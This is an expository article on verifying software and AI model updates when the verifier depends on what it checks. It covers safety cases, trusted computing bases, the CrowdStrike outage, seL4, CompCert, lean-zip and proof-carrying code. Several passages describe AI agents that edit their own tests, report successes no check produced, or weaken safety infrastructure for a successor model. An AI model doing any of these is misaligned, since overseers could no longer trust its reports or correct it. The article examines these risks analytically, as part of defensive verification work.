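# Self-Referential Verification of Updated AI Models and Software

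## How the safety case for an update comes to depend on its verifier

In self-referential verification, the check on a new version of a program or an AI model depends, wholly or partly, on the version being checked. An update replaces the current version with a new one, called the successor. Updating an ordinary program means installing new code or configuration data, while updating an AI model mostly means installing new weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. Before the switch, a developer has to decide whether the successor is fit to run, and for anything of realistic size, the developer relies on other software to decide.

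Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Updates cause problems with scope because a safety case describes one version of a system and an update changes that system. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the developer allows in advance for a year of improvements in prompting and some further training, and must write a new case once the model exceeds those allowances.

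The evidence in the safety case is measured against a specification, which states exactly what the update must satisfy, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own arrays. The verifier is whatever decides whether the update meets that specification. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, an analysis tool, or another AI model acting as a judge.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts something that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification. A verifier that rejects every update is sound but useless. Safety depends on soundness. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes proof checkers written by AI agents. These checkers read a certificate (evidence, such as a formal proof, that a simple program can check) and accept or reject it. Philipp writes that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never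 soundness". Working verifiers tend to be neither fully sound nor complete. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of one test suite for coding agents that found 28 defects in the verifier itself, including 24 false negatives and 2 false positives.

### The argument and its premises

Stripped down, the argument for installing an update runs as follows.

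1. Acceptance: the verifier accepted the update.
2. Soundness: whatever the verifier accepts meets the specification.
3. Specification: whatever meets the specification is safe in the place where it will run.
4. Identity: the version that the developer installs is the version that the verifier checked.

Therefore the update is safe. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

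The screen shows a report of the verifier's verdict, which can differ from the verdict itself. Philipp's project tested its checkers by deliberately damaging them. One damaged version, in which the calls that end the program were swapped, still passed formal verification but printed "verified" on every rejection. Philipp's threat model also includes an AI agent that reports a success no check produced.

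Most of the difficulties discussed later call the verifier's soundness into question. Bugs can make a proof checker unsound. Results in logic limit how far a formal theory can establish its own soundness. An AI model that judges another model's new weights has a record on past tests but no proof of soundness, and an agent that can edit its own tests can make them unsound. Safety cases often omit the premise that the verifier is sound, so readers have to supply it themselves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, takes test results, certificates and proofs as evidence but "does not model the verification processes that produce them".

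The specification premise hides a further joint. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, borrow a notation from requirements engineering in which *R* is what people actually require, *S* the written specification, *W* the assumptions about the environment and *P* the program. Correct development then needs two things:

*P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*,

where ⊨ means "guarantees". Checking a program against its specification can establish only the left-hand statement. Whether *S* and *W* are the right things to check against is a matter for human judgement and for experience in use. Philipp's project freezes each specification after review so that the agents cannot weaken it, and Philipp is frank that this protects the specification's integrity and not its correctness. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against machine-checked mathematics,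 give an old example. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids the theorem was about. For AI models the gap is wider, since nobody can yet write down what a safe language model must satisfy in the way one can for a sorting routine.

It can be hard to establish that what was checked is what will run. People usually check source code, but machines run the compiled version, and a compiler that compiles its own next version can pass on a fault that appears in no source file. With AI models, it can be unclear what is being checked. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written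 by the external reviewers, reports that they could not tell whether "AI model" there meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails, so it is unclear whether the case would cover an update to any of those.

The trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure could make the safety claim false without any check detecting it. It includes everything the safety argument relies on that is not itself checked, even the routine that prints the verdict.

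### Three forms of the circularity

"Who checks the checker?" is the usual way of putting the worry about soundness, and it runs together three different problems.

**The verifier is itself unverified.** DeMillo and Lipton raise this objection to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. They argue that accepting a Lean-verified proof requires trusting the kernel, the C++ compiler that built it, and the operating system beneath both. One could check each of these, but only with another tool that itself needs checking. This is a regress rather than a circle, because each check depends on a new tool and never on one already in the chain.

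A developer can stop the regress by picking a part small enough for people to read and test by other means, and admitting that the argument depends on trusting that part. DeMillo and Lipton think this only hides the trust behind software. Philipp addresses the same difficulty with a manifest that lists, for each program, everything a user still has to take on trust. The regress argument shows that certainty is out of reach, but it doesn't show that shrinking the unchecked part is worthless, though DeMillo and Lipton write as if it does.

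**The system being checked built or maintains the verifier.** A common example is a coding agent that writes a program and then writes the tests for it. Sion and April point out that if the agent has misread the specification, the program and the tests will agree with each other and both will be wrong. The argument is circular here because the tests are good evidence only if the agent understood the task, which is what they were supposed to check.

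Sion and April also ran an experiment on three small services that they had seeded with 46 faults. A verifier that started from a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different provider as the verifier did not improve detection further. The builder's programs were correct, though, so the experiment showed builders testing too little but gave no example of the shared misreading that most worries Sion and April.

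The circularity is more direct for Philipp's checkers. They were verified by a tool called Verus, which relies on the answers of a solver called z3, and part of the checkers' job is to check z3's answers. A second set of checkers avoids this circularity. Philipp's agents proved them correct in Isabelle, a different proof assistant with its own small kernel. The same problem arises when AI models help to test their successors, but there far less can be firmly established. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case describe how a model now in use might weaken a company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and so leave openings for its successor to exploit.

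An update can also replace the verifier. A new release of a proof assistant may include a new kernel, and an agent that improves itself may rewrite the tests that decide which improvements it keeps. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that changing the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification results. It therefore distinguishes three claims, which need separate evidence: that one update is good, that its benefits last in later versions, and that the new mechanism will keep producing good updates.

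The safety case becomes circular only when the update is installed. Until then, the old verifier can check the whole package, including the new verifier. After installation, only the new verifier is in use. Its soundness depends on the update having been good, but any new check of the update relies on that same verifier. Wrongly accepting an update can therefore remove the means of detecting the mistake.

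An AI system that rewrites itself and its own tests in a single step has all three problems at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

This can happen with ordinary software, without any AI. CrowdStrike sells security software whose sensor runs on customers' Windows machines inside the operating-system kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. To detect new attacks, the company sends the sensor small configuration files that change what it looks for without changing its code. A program called the Content Validator checks these files before the company releases them.

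CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 the company released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined the template listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the tests and the early configuration files all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first field, so the sensor never tried to read that value. On 19 July a new file put a real criterion in that field. The validator, which was written for 21 inputs, accepted the file. Sensors then tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

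CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes, less than one percent of all Windows machines. But those machines were important, and Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that one in four Fortune 500 companies suffered a disruption.

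CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists three grounds for releasing the file: the March test of the template, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier files that had worked. None of these tested for the bug. The March test and the earlier files had never exercised the twenty-first field, and the validator assumed that the count in dispute was correct.

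CrowdStrike blames a bug in the validator, which would make soundness the premise that failed. One can also read it as a failure of specification, because the validator compared each file with the template's definition, and the file did fit that definition. On this reading, the error was an assumption about the environment, that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's eventual repair fits this reading, since it changed the sensor to supply 21 values and left the definition as it was. Soundness is always relative to a specification, so when nobody has written the specification down exactly, people can argue indefinitely about which premise failed.

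CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the new content in an interface that used the same definitions file. Because of that file, the interface included a twenty-first field and the validator expected one. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term common-cause failures for multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". For updates, a common-cause failure is one fault that damages both the update and the verifier that should catch it. Running the validator twice would not have helped, nor would adding a second validator that read the same file.

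Some of CrowdStrike's remedies improve the checks made before release, and others prevent or limit harm if the validator errs again. The validator now checks that criteria don't cover more fields than the sensor supplies, and another check confirms that the field counts agree when the sensor's code is compiled. CrowdStrike also expanded its tests to try a real criterion on every field, and began to test every new file instead of only the first for each template. Two outside firms began reviewing the code. To guard against further validator errors, the sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a bad file of this kind no longer crashes the machine. New files go first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

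DeepMind argued that an AI model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. Reviewers of its safety case reply that in the CrowdStrike outage, one accepted change caused severe harm without any concealment. The change needed only a privileged route to millions of machines and a check that failed.

### What a shared fault does to the odds

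A small calculation shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose that 1% of proposed updates are unsafe, that the verifier misses 1% of the unsafe ones, and that it passes 99.9% of the safe ones. Out of all proposals, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 are unsafe and get through, while 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 are safe and get through. The chance that an accepted update is unsafe is therefore

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.98901) ≈ 0.0001,

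or about one in 10,000. Over 100 accepted updates, if each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe update is about 1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of unsafe updates the fault that spoils the update also makes the verifier miss it. In the other 95% the verifier performs as before. Its overall miss rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

nearly six times what it was, although the verifier is no worse at catching ordinary faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They take it from reliability engineering, where the share of misses that come from the common cause has the name beta factor. Here it is 0.05 / 0.0595, or 84%.

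| Assumption | Verifier's miss rate | Unsafe among accepted updates | At least one unsafe in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared faults | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Shared fault in 5% of unsafe updates | 5.95% | 6 in 10,000 | 6% |
| The same, with a verifier ten times better on other faults | 5.1% | 5 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Shared fault in 2.5% of unsafe updates | 3.5% | 3.5 in 10,000 | 3.5% |

Halving the shared faults helps much more than making the verifier ten times better at everything else, which barely helps. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that adding verifiers with the same weakness cannot bring the miss rate below the shared 5%, no matter how many are added.

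The inputs are made up, and a developer would find the 5% hardest to estimate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats independence as a property of a builder and verifier as a pair, since a verifier may be independent of one builder but not of another. It proposes measuring this by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere, which would give a ratio of about six in the example above. Similarly, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a verifier can do very well on test data with random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make. A developer who tested the example's verifier only on artificially seeded faults would measure a miss rate of 1%, even though the rate on real updates was close to 6%.

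## The trusted computing base: what has to be taken on trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts whose failure could make the safety claim false without any check detecting it. A fault shared by an update and its verifier can go undetected anywhere in the TCB. What the TCB includes depends on the claim and on the checks that someone will actually run.

A large, unreliable program can stay outside the TCB if a later check covers its output. For example, the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) has programs called tactics, which build proofs and may call any outside tool. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) points out that tactics do not enlarge the TCB, because the Coq kernel rechecks the finished proof. If the kernel is sound, a buggy tactic can waste time but cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

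*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states that "a trusted system must be trusted for something", so the same part can be in the TCB for one claim and outside it for another.

### Origins in military security

By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified work on one computer and to let people without full clearance use it. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user to access data or a program against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

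Anderson's panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory check suspended, so the panel had to count the operating system as part of the security mechanism. The operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The panel also worried about the tools that would build a secure system. Anderson wrote that builders should either certify that their compilers contain no hidden trapdoors or check the compilers' output independently, and engineers still choose between these two options.

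Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) defined the term as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, widened this to all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The boundary was drawn so that nobody would need to trust anything outside it. The new definition did not require a TCB to be small, so it could be a compact security kernel or an entire operating system. This let evaluators rate commercial products that would have failed Anderson's size requirement, though only in the lower classes. The Department of Defense still wanted each TCB to be as simple as its job allowed.

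People who prove programs correct have kept the term "trusted computing base" (TCB), but their TCB supports a claim such as "this program meets its specification" rather than a rule about who may read which file.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A part is trusted, in the technical sense, if its failure would break the claim, so calling a part trusted points out a danger. It is trustworthy if there is good reason to think that it will not fail. A part can have either property without the other. CrowdStrike trusted its Content Validator, which turned out not to be trustworthy for files that used the twenty-first field. A carefully tested calculator on the same engineers' desks might have been trustworthy without being trusted for anything.

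A developer can respond to that danger in two ways: either move a part out of the TCB, usually by checking its output, or collect evidence that the part is trustworthy. The blog post *trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008) harshly criticizes one kind of evidence, certificates issued under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products. It calls the scheme a glorified quality-management process that guarantees no security, and recommends shrinking the TCB instead. This recommendation suited the post's publisher, OK Labs, which sold an operating-system kernel with as few as 20,000 lines of security-critical code.

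### The parts behind a machine-checked program

Suppose that a developer has proved in a proof assistant that a program meets its specification, and now wants to claim that the program will behave accordingly when it runs. That claim relies on all of the following:

- the logic, which must be consistent, because anything at all follows from a contradiction
- the proof assistant's kernel, which must accept only valid proofs
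- the specification, which must mean what its readers think it means
- the compiler, along with any tool that first translates the program out of the proof assistant's own language
- the runtime, the ready-made code that allocates memory and reads files on the program's behalf
- the operating system, which loads the program and keeps other programs out of its memory
- the hardware

Mistakes can also arise where two of these parts meet. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example with Coq, whose users often translate their programs into another language, OCaml, to run them. A user can tell Coq to assume that an outside function always returns at least 3, then supply OCaml code for it that returns 0. Coq will prove that a test of this property always gives "true", but the program will print "false". The kernel, the translator and the OCaml compiler have all worked correctly. The error comes from the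 user's false assumption, which none of these tools is designed to check.

### seL4 and CompCert compared

seL4 and CompCert are well-known verified systems whose developers have published what their proofs assume. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C and assembly code and more than 500,000 lines of proof (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018, *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*). Its assumptions are set out in *What the Proofs Assume*. CompCert is a compiler for critical software written in C. According to the CompCert manual, its main theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program into machine-level code without reporting an error, the code's observable behavior is one the source program allowed, or an improvement on it. Running time and memory use do not count as observable.

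| Part | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Higher-order logic | Coq's type theory with three added axioms |
| Proof kernel | Isabelle/HOL's, with a separate small checker available | Coq's, with a partly independent checker available |
| Specification | The formal description of the kernel, and hand-made arguments about virtual memory | Formal definitions of C and of each processor's assembly language |
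| Compiler | Out of the TCB on some processors, where other tools check its output | Coq's translator and the OCaml compiler, which build CompCert; the external preprocessor, assembler and linker |
| Runtime | None, but about 340 lines of assembly code | OCaml's runtime and standard library |
| Operating system | Its own boot code, about 1,200 lines | Whichever one CompCert runs on |
| Hardware | Processor, caches, and devices that write to memory directly | The machine that compiles and the machine that runs the result |

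The largest difference is in the treatment of the compiler. The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct (Klein 2009). Sewell and his co-workers then set out to remove that assumption by proving that the machine code GCC, an ordinary compiler, produced for seL4 matches the C source. This is Anderson's option of checking the output. CompCert's developers took the other option and proved the compiler itself correct, once, for all the programs it might compile.

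Compiling seL4 with CompCert may not be enough to combine their correctness proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, who objects that the two projects use different logics and may not make the same assumptions about what C programs mean. Proofs of connected parts can be combined only if their specifications agree where the parts meet. Otherwise, a program proved correct under one reading of C and compiled correctly under a slightly different one may still do the wrong thing.

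Checking the compiler's output removes the compiler from the TCB but adds the tools that compare seL4's machine code with its source. Two of these tools, Z3 and SONOLAR, are automatic solvers, and seL4's developers acknowledge that they offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. To prove that seL4 keeps secrets, the developers also assume that their hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and they acknowledge that this is false because the model leaves out timing. The secrecy proof therefore holds only for the channels in the model. The proof that seL4 meets its specification doesn't use this assumption.

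CompCert's proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, and the bugs that people have found are in the unproved part. The CompCert manual quotes a team that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to various developers. After about six processor-years of testing, the team could not get the 2011 development version of CompCert to generate wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a bug outside the proofs. In one program, an array's length depended on a variable *t*, and two variables had that name. CompCert picked the wrong one and made the array three bytes long where the C standard requires four. The theorem still held because it applies to the program as CompCert has read it, and CompCert had misread this one.

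### lean-zip

A more recent case shows how much can depend on where the boundary lies. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the Lean proof assistant, announced in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new library, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about it, of which the main one is

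decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

for every compression level *l* and every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 1024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The size limit is a by-product of how Claude constructed the proof.

This is a strong result, since no test suite could try every possible input, but it does not establish that lean-zip works. The equation alone would hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing. It also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker would send other data.

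*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an outside tester then attacked the library. The tester deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work would not learn that the code had been verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many mutated inputs and check for crashes. In 105 million runs, the code compiled from Lean produced no memory errors. The agent found two bugs elsewhere, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

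One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the actual size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded content size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program, so an attacker could deny service to its users. Claude had proved nothing about this part, and nobody had written a specification for it.

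The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. A 64-bit machine computes this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible value, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads up to *n* bytes from a file into a 23-byte space and overwrites the memory after it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and so potentially any Lean program that reads files.

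Neither bug is a counterexample to the theorem. A counterexample would be data under the size limit that changed when the two functions compressed and then decompressed it. The theorem concerns mathematical functions, which cannot run out of memory or overflow. Anyone can recheck the proof without running lean-zip, so the tester goes too far in writing that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct. But the further claim that the compiled program behaves like the functions in the proof does depend on the runtime.

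Programmers who discussed the findings online complained that the post's title suggested a flaw in Lean's proof, although the tester had found no errors in verified code. They were right, and the post itself says that both bugs lay outside the proofs. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that someone whose machine an attacker has taken over will not care which layer failed. The two sides were defending different claims. The TCB excludes Lean's runtime if the claim is only that the decompression function reverses the compression function, but it includes both the runtime and the archive reader if the claim is that lean-zip is safe to use on a stranger's file. The announcement had described the part to trust as a few thousand lines of kernel code, which is right for the first claim but omits far too much for the second.

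The 105 million clean runs are weaker evidence for the proof than they seem, because fuzzers of this kind mostly detect crashes and memory errors. Lean's design prevents many of those errors in any program, verified or not, and the theorem concerns a different property.

### Counting lines

Engineers often report the size of a TCB in lines of code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) defends this measure as crude but better than none, because it reflects how much a person would have to read and understand. The paper cites a study that found about one security bug for every 3,000 lines in early web browsers that could run Java programs. At that rate, a Java system with a TCB of 200,000 lines would contain about 67 such bugs, and the paper's own system, with under 2,700 lines, would contain about one.

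The rate is an average over ordinary code, but lines in a TCB differ greatly in what they can damage. Of those 2,700 lines, 1,865 are specification, mostly a description of what each processor instruction does. Appel and colleagues note that a wrong definition there "will lead to the proof of the wrong theorem", and the checker would correctly accept that proof. In an example from Monniaux and Boulmé, a programmer means to tell Coq to assume a natural number smaller than 10, but types "0" instead of "10". No natural number is smaller than 0, so the assumption is a contradiction, and from it Coq will prove any statement, including that any program is correct. Programmers can guard against this by proving that a number of the required kind exists before assuming one.

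A smaller TCB can be riskier than a larger one. Some researchers want proof assistants to generate machine code directly, which would take the OCaml compiler out of the TCB. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this is safer, because many people use the OCaml compiler every day and report its faults, whereas a special-purpose generator might serve only a handful of projects. Coq's own translator has this weakness, since CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses it. These line counts also leave out hardware. Line count is a fair estimate of the work needed to inspect a program, and it helps in comparing two programs that do the same job, but it is a poor estimate of risk.

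### Tools without a proof

Most tools come with no proof of soundness, but engineers in regulated industries still have to use them. In civil aviation, DO-178C is the standard for software aboard aircraft, and DO-330, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers the tools that build and check that software. A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to automate, reduce or replace a step that DO-178C requires and does not verify the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means giving the regulator evidence that it is fit for that particular use. For compilers, companies commonly verify the output instead. According to the CompCert manual, this requires extra testing and reviews of the generated assembly code for critical software, which are difficult and costly.

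The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool under DO-330 depends on the harm that the aircraft software could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor), and on the errors that a failure of the tool could let through. The standard has five tool qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What a failure of the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
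| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company has also cut other checks or safeguards because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's makers must work about as rigorously as the makers of the most critical aircraft software. At TQL-5, the company mainly has to state what it needs the tool to do and show that the tool does it, without examining the tool's design. A proof checker would normally count as a tool that can only miss errors, but it moves up a row if the company drops other kinds of checks because of the proofs.

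These rules are less strict on verifiers than on code generators because a faulty verifier does harm only if the software also contains an error for it to miss, while a faulty code generator can cause an accident by itself. That reasoning holds only if the two failures are independent, which they are not when one fault causes both, as the error in CrowdStrike's definitions file did.

Qualification also covers only one version of a tool for one use. When the tool changes, the company has to work out what the change affects and replace any evidence that no longer holds.

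## Proof-carrying code: shipping an update with its own proof

Proof-carrying code (PCC) removes most of the need to qualify the tools that produce a program. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it is safe, and the receiver checks the proof before running it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to programs that users want to run inside an operating system, where one stray memory access can crash the machine.

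PCC works because proofs are much harder to find than to check. Finding one may take a large theorem prover, a lot of computing time and some human help, and no procedure succeeds for every safe program. A short program can check a finished proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. Necula and Lee leave the search to the supplier (the code producer) and the checking to the receiver (the code consumer). The producer can be careless or hostile, and the theorem prover can be full of bugs, because a bad proof will fail the check. PCC extends the division of work between Coq's tactics and its kernel to parties who have no reason to trust each other.

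### The protocol

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which is the specification that every program must meet. It contains a verification-condition generator ("condition generator" for short), which turns any program into a logical formula. It also contains the axioms and rules for proving such formulas, and a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees whenever it calls the program.
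2. The producer compiles the program and runs the condition generator on the machine code. If the resulting formula is true, the program cannot violate the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and packs it into one file with the machine code.
4. The consumer takes the machine code out of the file, runs its own copy of the condition generator on it, and checks that the enclosed proof is a valid proof of the formula that comes out.
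5. If the proof passes, the consumer installs the program and can run it any number of times without further checks.

In step 4 the consumer itself derives the formula to be proved from the machine code that will run, so it knows that the proof is about the version it is installing. If it took the formula from the file instead, a producer could enclose a valid proof of something irrelevant. The consumer also doesn't need to trust the producer's compiler, because a compiler bug that made the program unsafe would make the formula false.

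### A packet filter, worked through

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small routines that check whether an application should receive each incoming network packet. Their policy lets a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. A filter may only branch forwards, which guarantees that it finishes, and it must not modify certain registers.

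Suppose that a filter starts by loading the eight bytes at offset 8 of the packet, which include the two that identify the packet's protocol. On the DEC Alpha processor that Necula and Lee used, the instruction is

LDQ r0, 8(r1)

which loads the 64-bit word at address r1 + 8 into register r0. To keep the example short, let the filter return immediately afterwards. The condition generator works backwards from the last instruction. For the return it writes down whatever must hold at the end, which under this policy is nothing. For the load it adds the requirement that the program may read the word at that address:

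rd(r1 ⊕ 8)

The symbol ⊕ means addition that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, as it does on the processor, so a proof has to cover any overflow like the one in Lean's runtime.

The precondition states what the producer may assume. Register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes, and the relevant parts are

r2 ≥ 64, and

rd(r1 ⊕ *i*) for every *i* that is a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ *i* < r2.

An Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long. The producer has to prove that rd(r1 ⊕ 8) follows from the precondition whatever the registers and memory contain. The proof takes *i* = 8 in the precondition. Since 8 is a nonnegative multiple of 8 and 8 < 64 ≤ r2, the precondition gives rd(r1 ⊕ 8).

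A load at offset 64 would have no such proof, because the packet might be exactly 64 bytes long. The producer could fix this by adding an instruction that skips the load unless r2 > 64. The condition generator treats each side of a branch separately, so the requirement would become "if r2 > 64, then rd(r1 ⊕ 64)", which is easy to prove. A producer who can't find a proof can often get one by adding a check like this, though it makes the program slightly slower.

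The formal policy allows slightly more than the English one. For a 65-byte packet, *i* = 64 qualifies, so a filter may read the eight bytes starting at offset 64, seven of which lie beyond the packet. This is safe as long as the operating system leaves readable space after each packet. The precondition assumes that it does, and every proof would still pass if that assumption were false.

### The 1996 experiment

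Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured the resulting files and the time needed to check the proofs.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size, with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
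| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Their theorem prover, which they call "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it could do so without help, thousands of times longer than it took to check the proof. The checker was about five pages of C.

Necula and Lee then timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. Untrusted filters were usually run at the time with the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. BPF filters were about ten times slower than the PCC filters, mostly because of interpretation. Software fault isolation gives a fairer measure of how much run-time checks slow a filter, because it inserts them directly into machine code. The same hand-written filters ran about 25% faster without these inserted checks than with them. The TCP filter's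 faster running made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with BPF, and after 28,000 when compared with software fault isolation. At the network's usual rate of about 1,000 packets a second, the first takes roughly one second and the second roughly half a minute.

These programs are tiny and contain no loops. To prove anything about a loop, the producer needs an invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. Checking the proof took only 3.6 ms, but they had to write the invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Proofs can also, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs did not.

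The proofs show that the filters are safe, but not that they are correct, so a filter that rejected every packet would still pass the check.

### Changing the code and the proof in transit

Suppose an attacker intercepts the example filter and replaces the 8 in its load instruction with 4096, to read memory beyond the packet. The consumer's condition generator produces rd(r1 ⊕ 4096), but the enclosed proof still proves rd(r1 ⊕ 8), so the consumer rejects the file. The attacker can rewrite the proof too, but a valid proof would have to show that 4096 is less than r2. If the proof rules are sound, no such proof exists, because the precondition guarantees only that r2 is at least 64.

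If the attacker changes the 8 to 16 and adjusts the proof to match, the new proof is valid, because 16 is also a multiple of 8 and less than 64. The consumer then installs the altered filter, which cannot read outside the packet but looks at the wrong bytes and may pass the wrong packets to the application. PCC protects the consumer only from harm that the policy covers, so this attack is an exception to Necula and Lee's claim that PCC binaries are "completely tamper-proof" because the consumer either detects a change or suffers no harm from it. An attacker could also send an old version of the program with its valid proof, bringing back a bug that the producer had fixed.

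A digital signature shows who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it would expose the change from 8 to 16. But a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, and Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), points out that even trusted people make mistakes. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 was genuine, so a signature check would have let it through. A PCC check would have stopped it only if the precondition had given the true length of the sensor's list rather than the length in the shared definitions file. A consumer can require both a signature and a proof, since they protect against different things.

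### The condition generator could be wrong

The consumer has to trust the policy as well as the checker, which was tiny in the 1996 experiment. If the condition generator omits the requirement for some instruction, the producer will prove the wrong formula and the checker will correctly accept the proof. A false axiom is just as bad, because it can let the producer prove that unsafe code is safe. Necula and Lee's prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic, and Necula admits to having chosen the axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding them as the need arose.

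The problem grew as researchers applied PCC to larger programs. Appel (2001) reports in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the condition generator in a later system from Cedilla Systems had 23,000 lines of C. Appel writes that proving a program of that size correct by machine would be "a daunting task".

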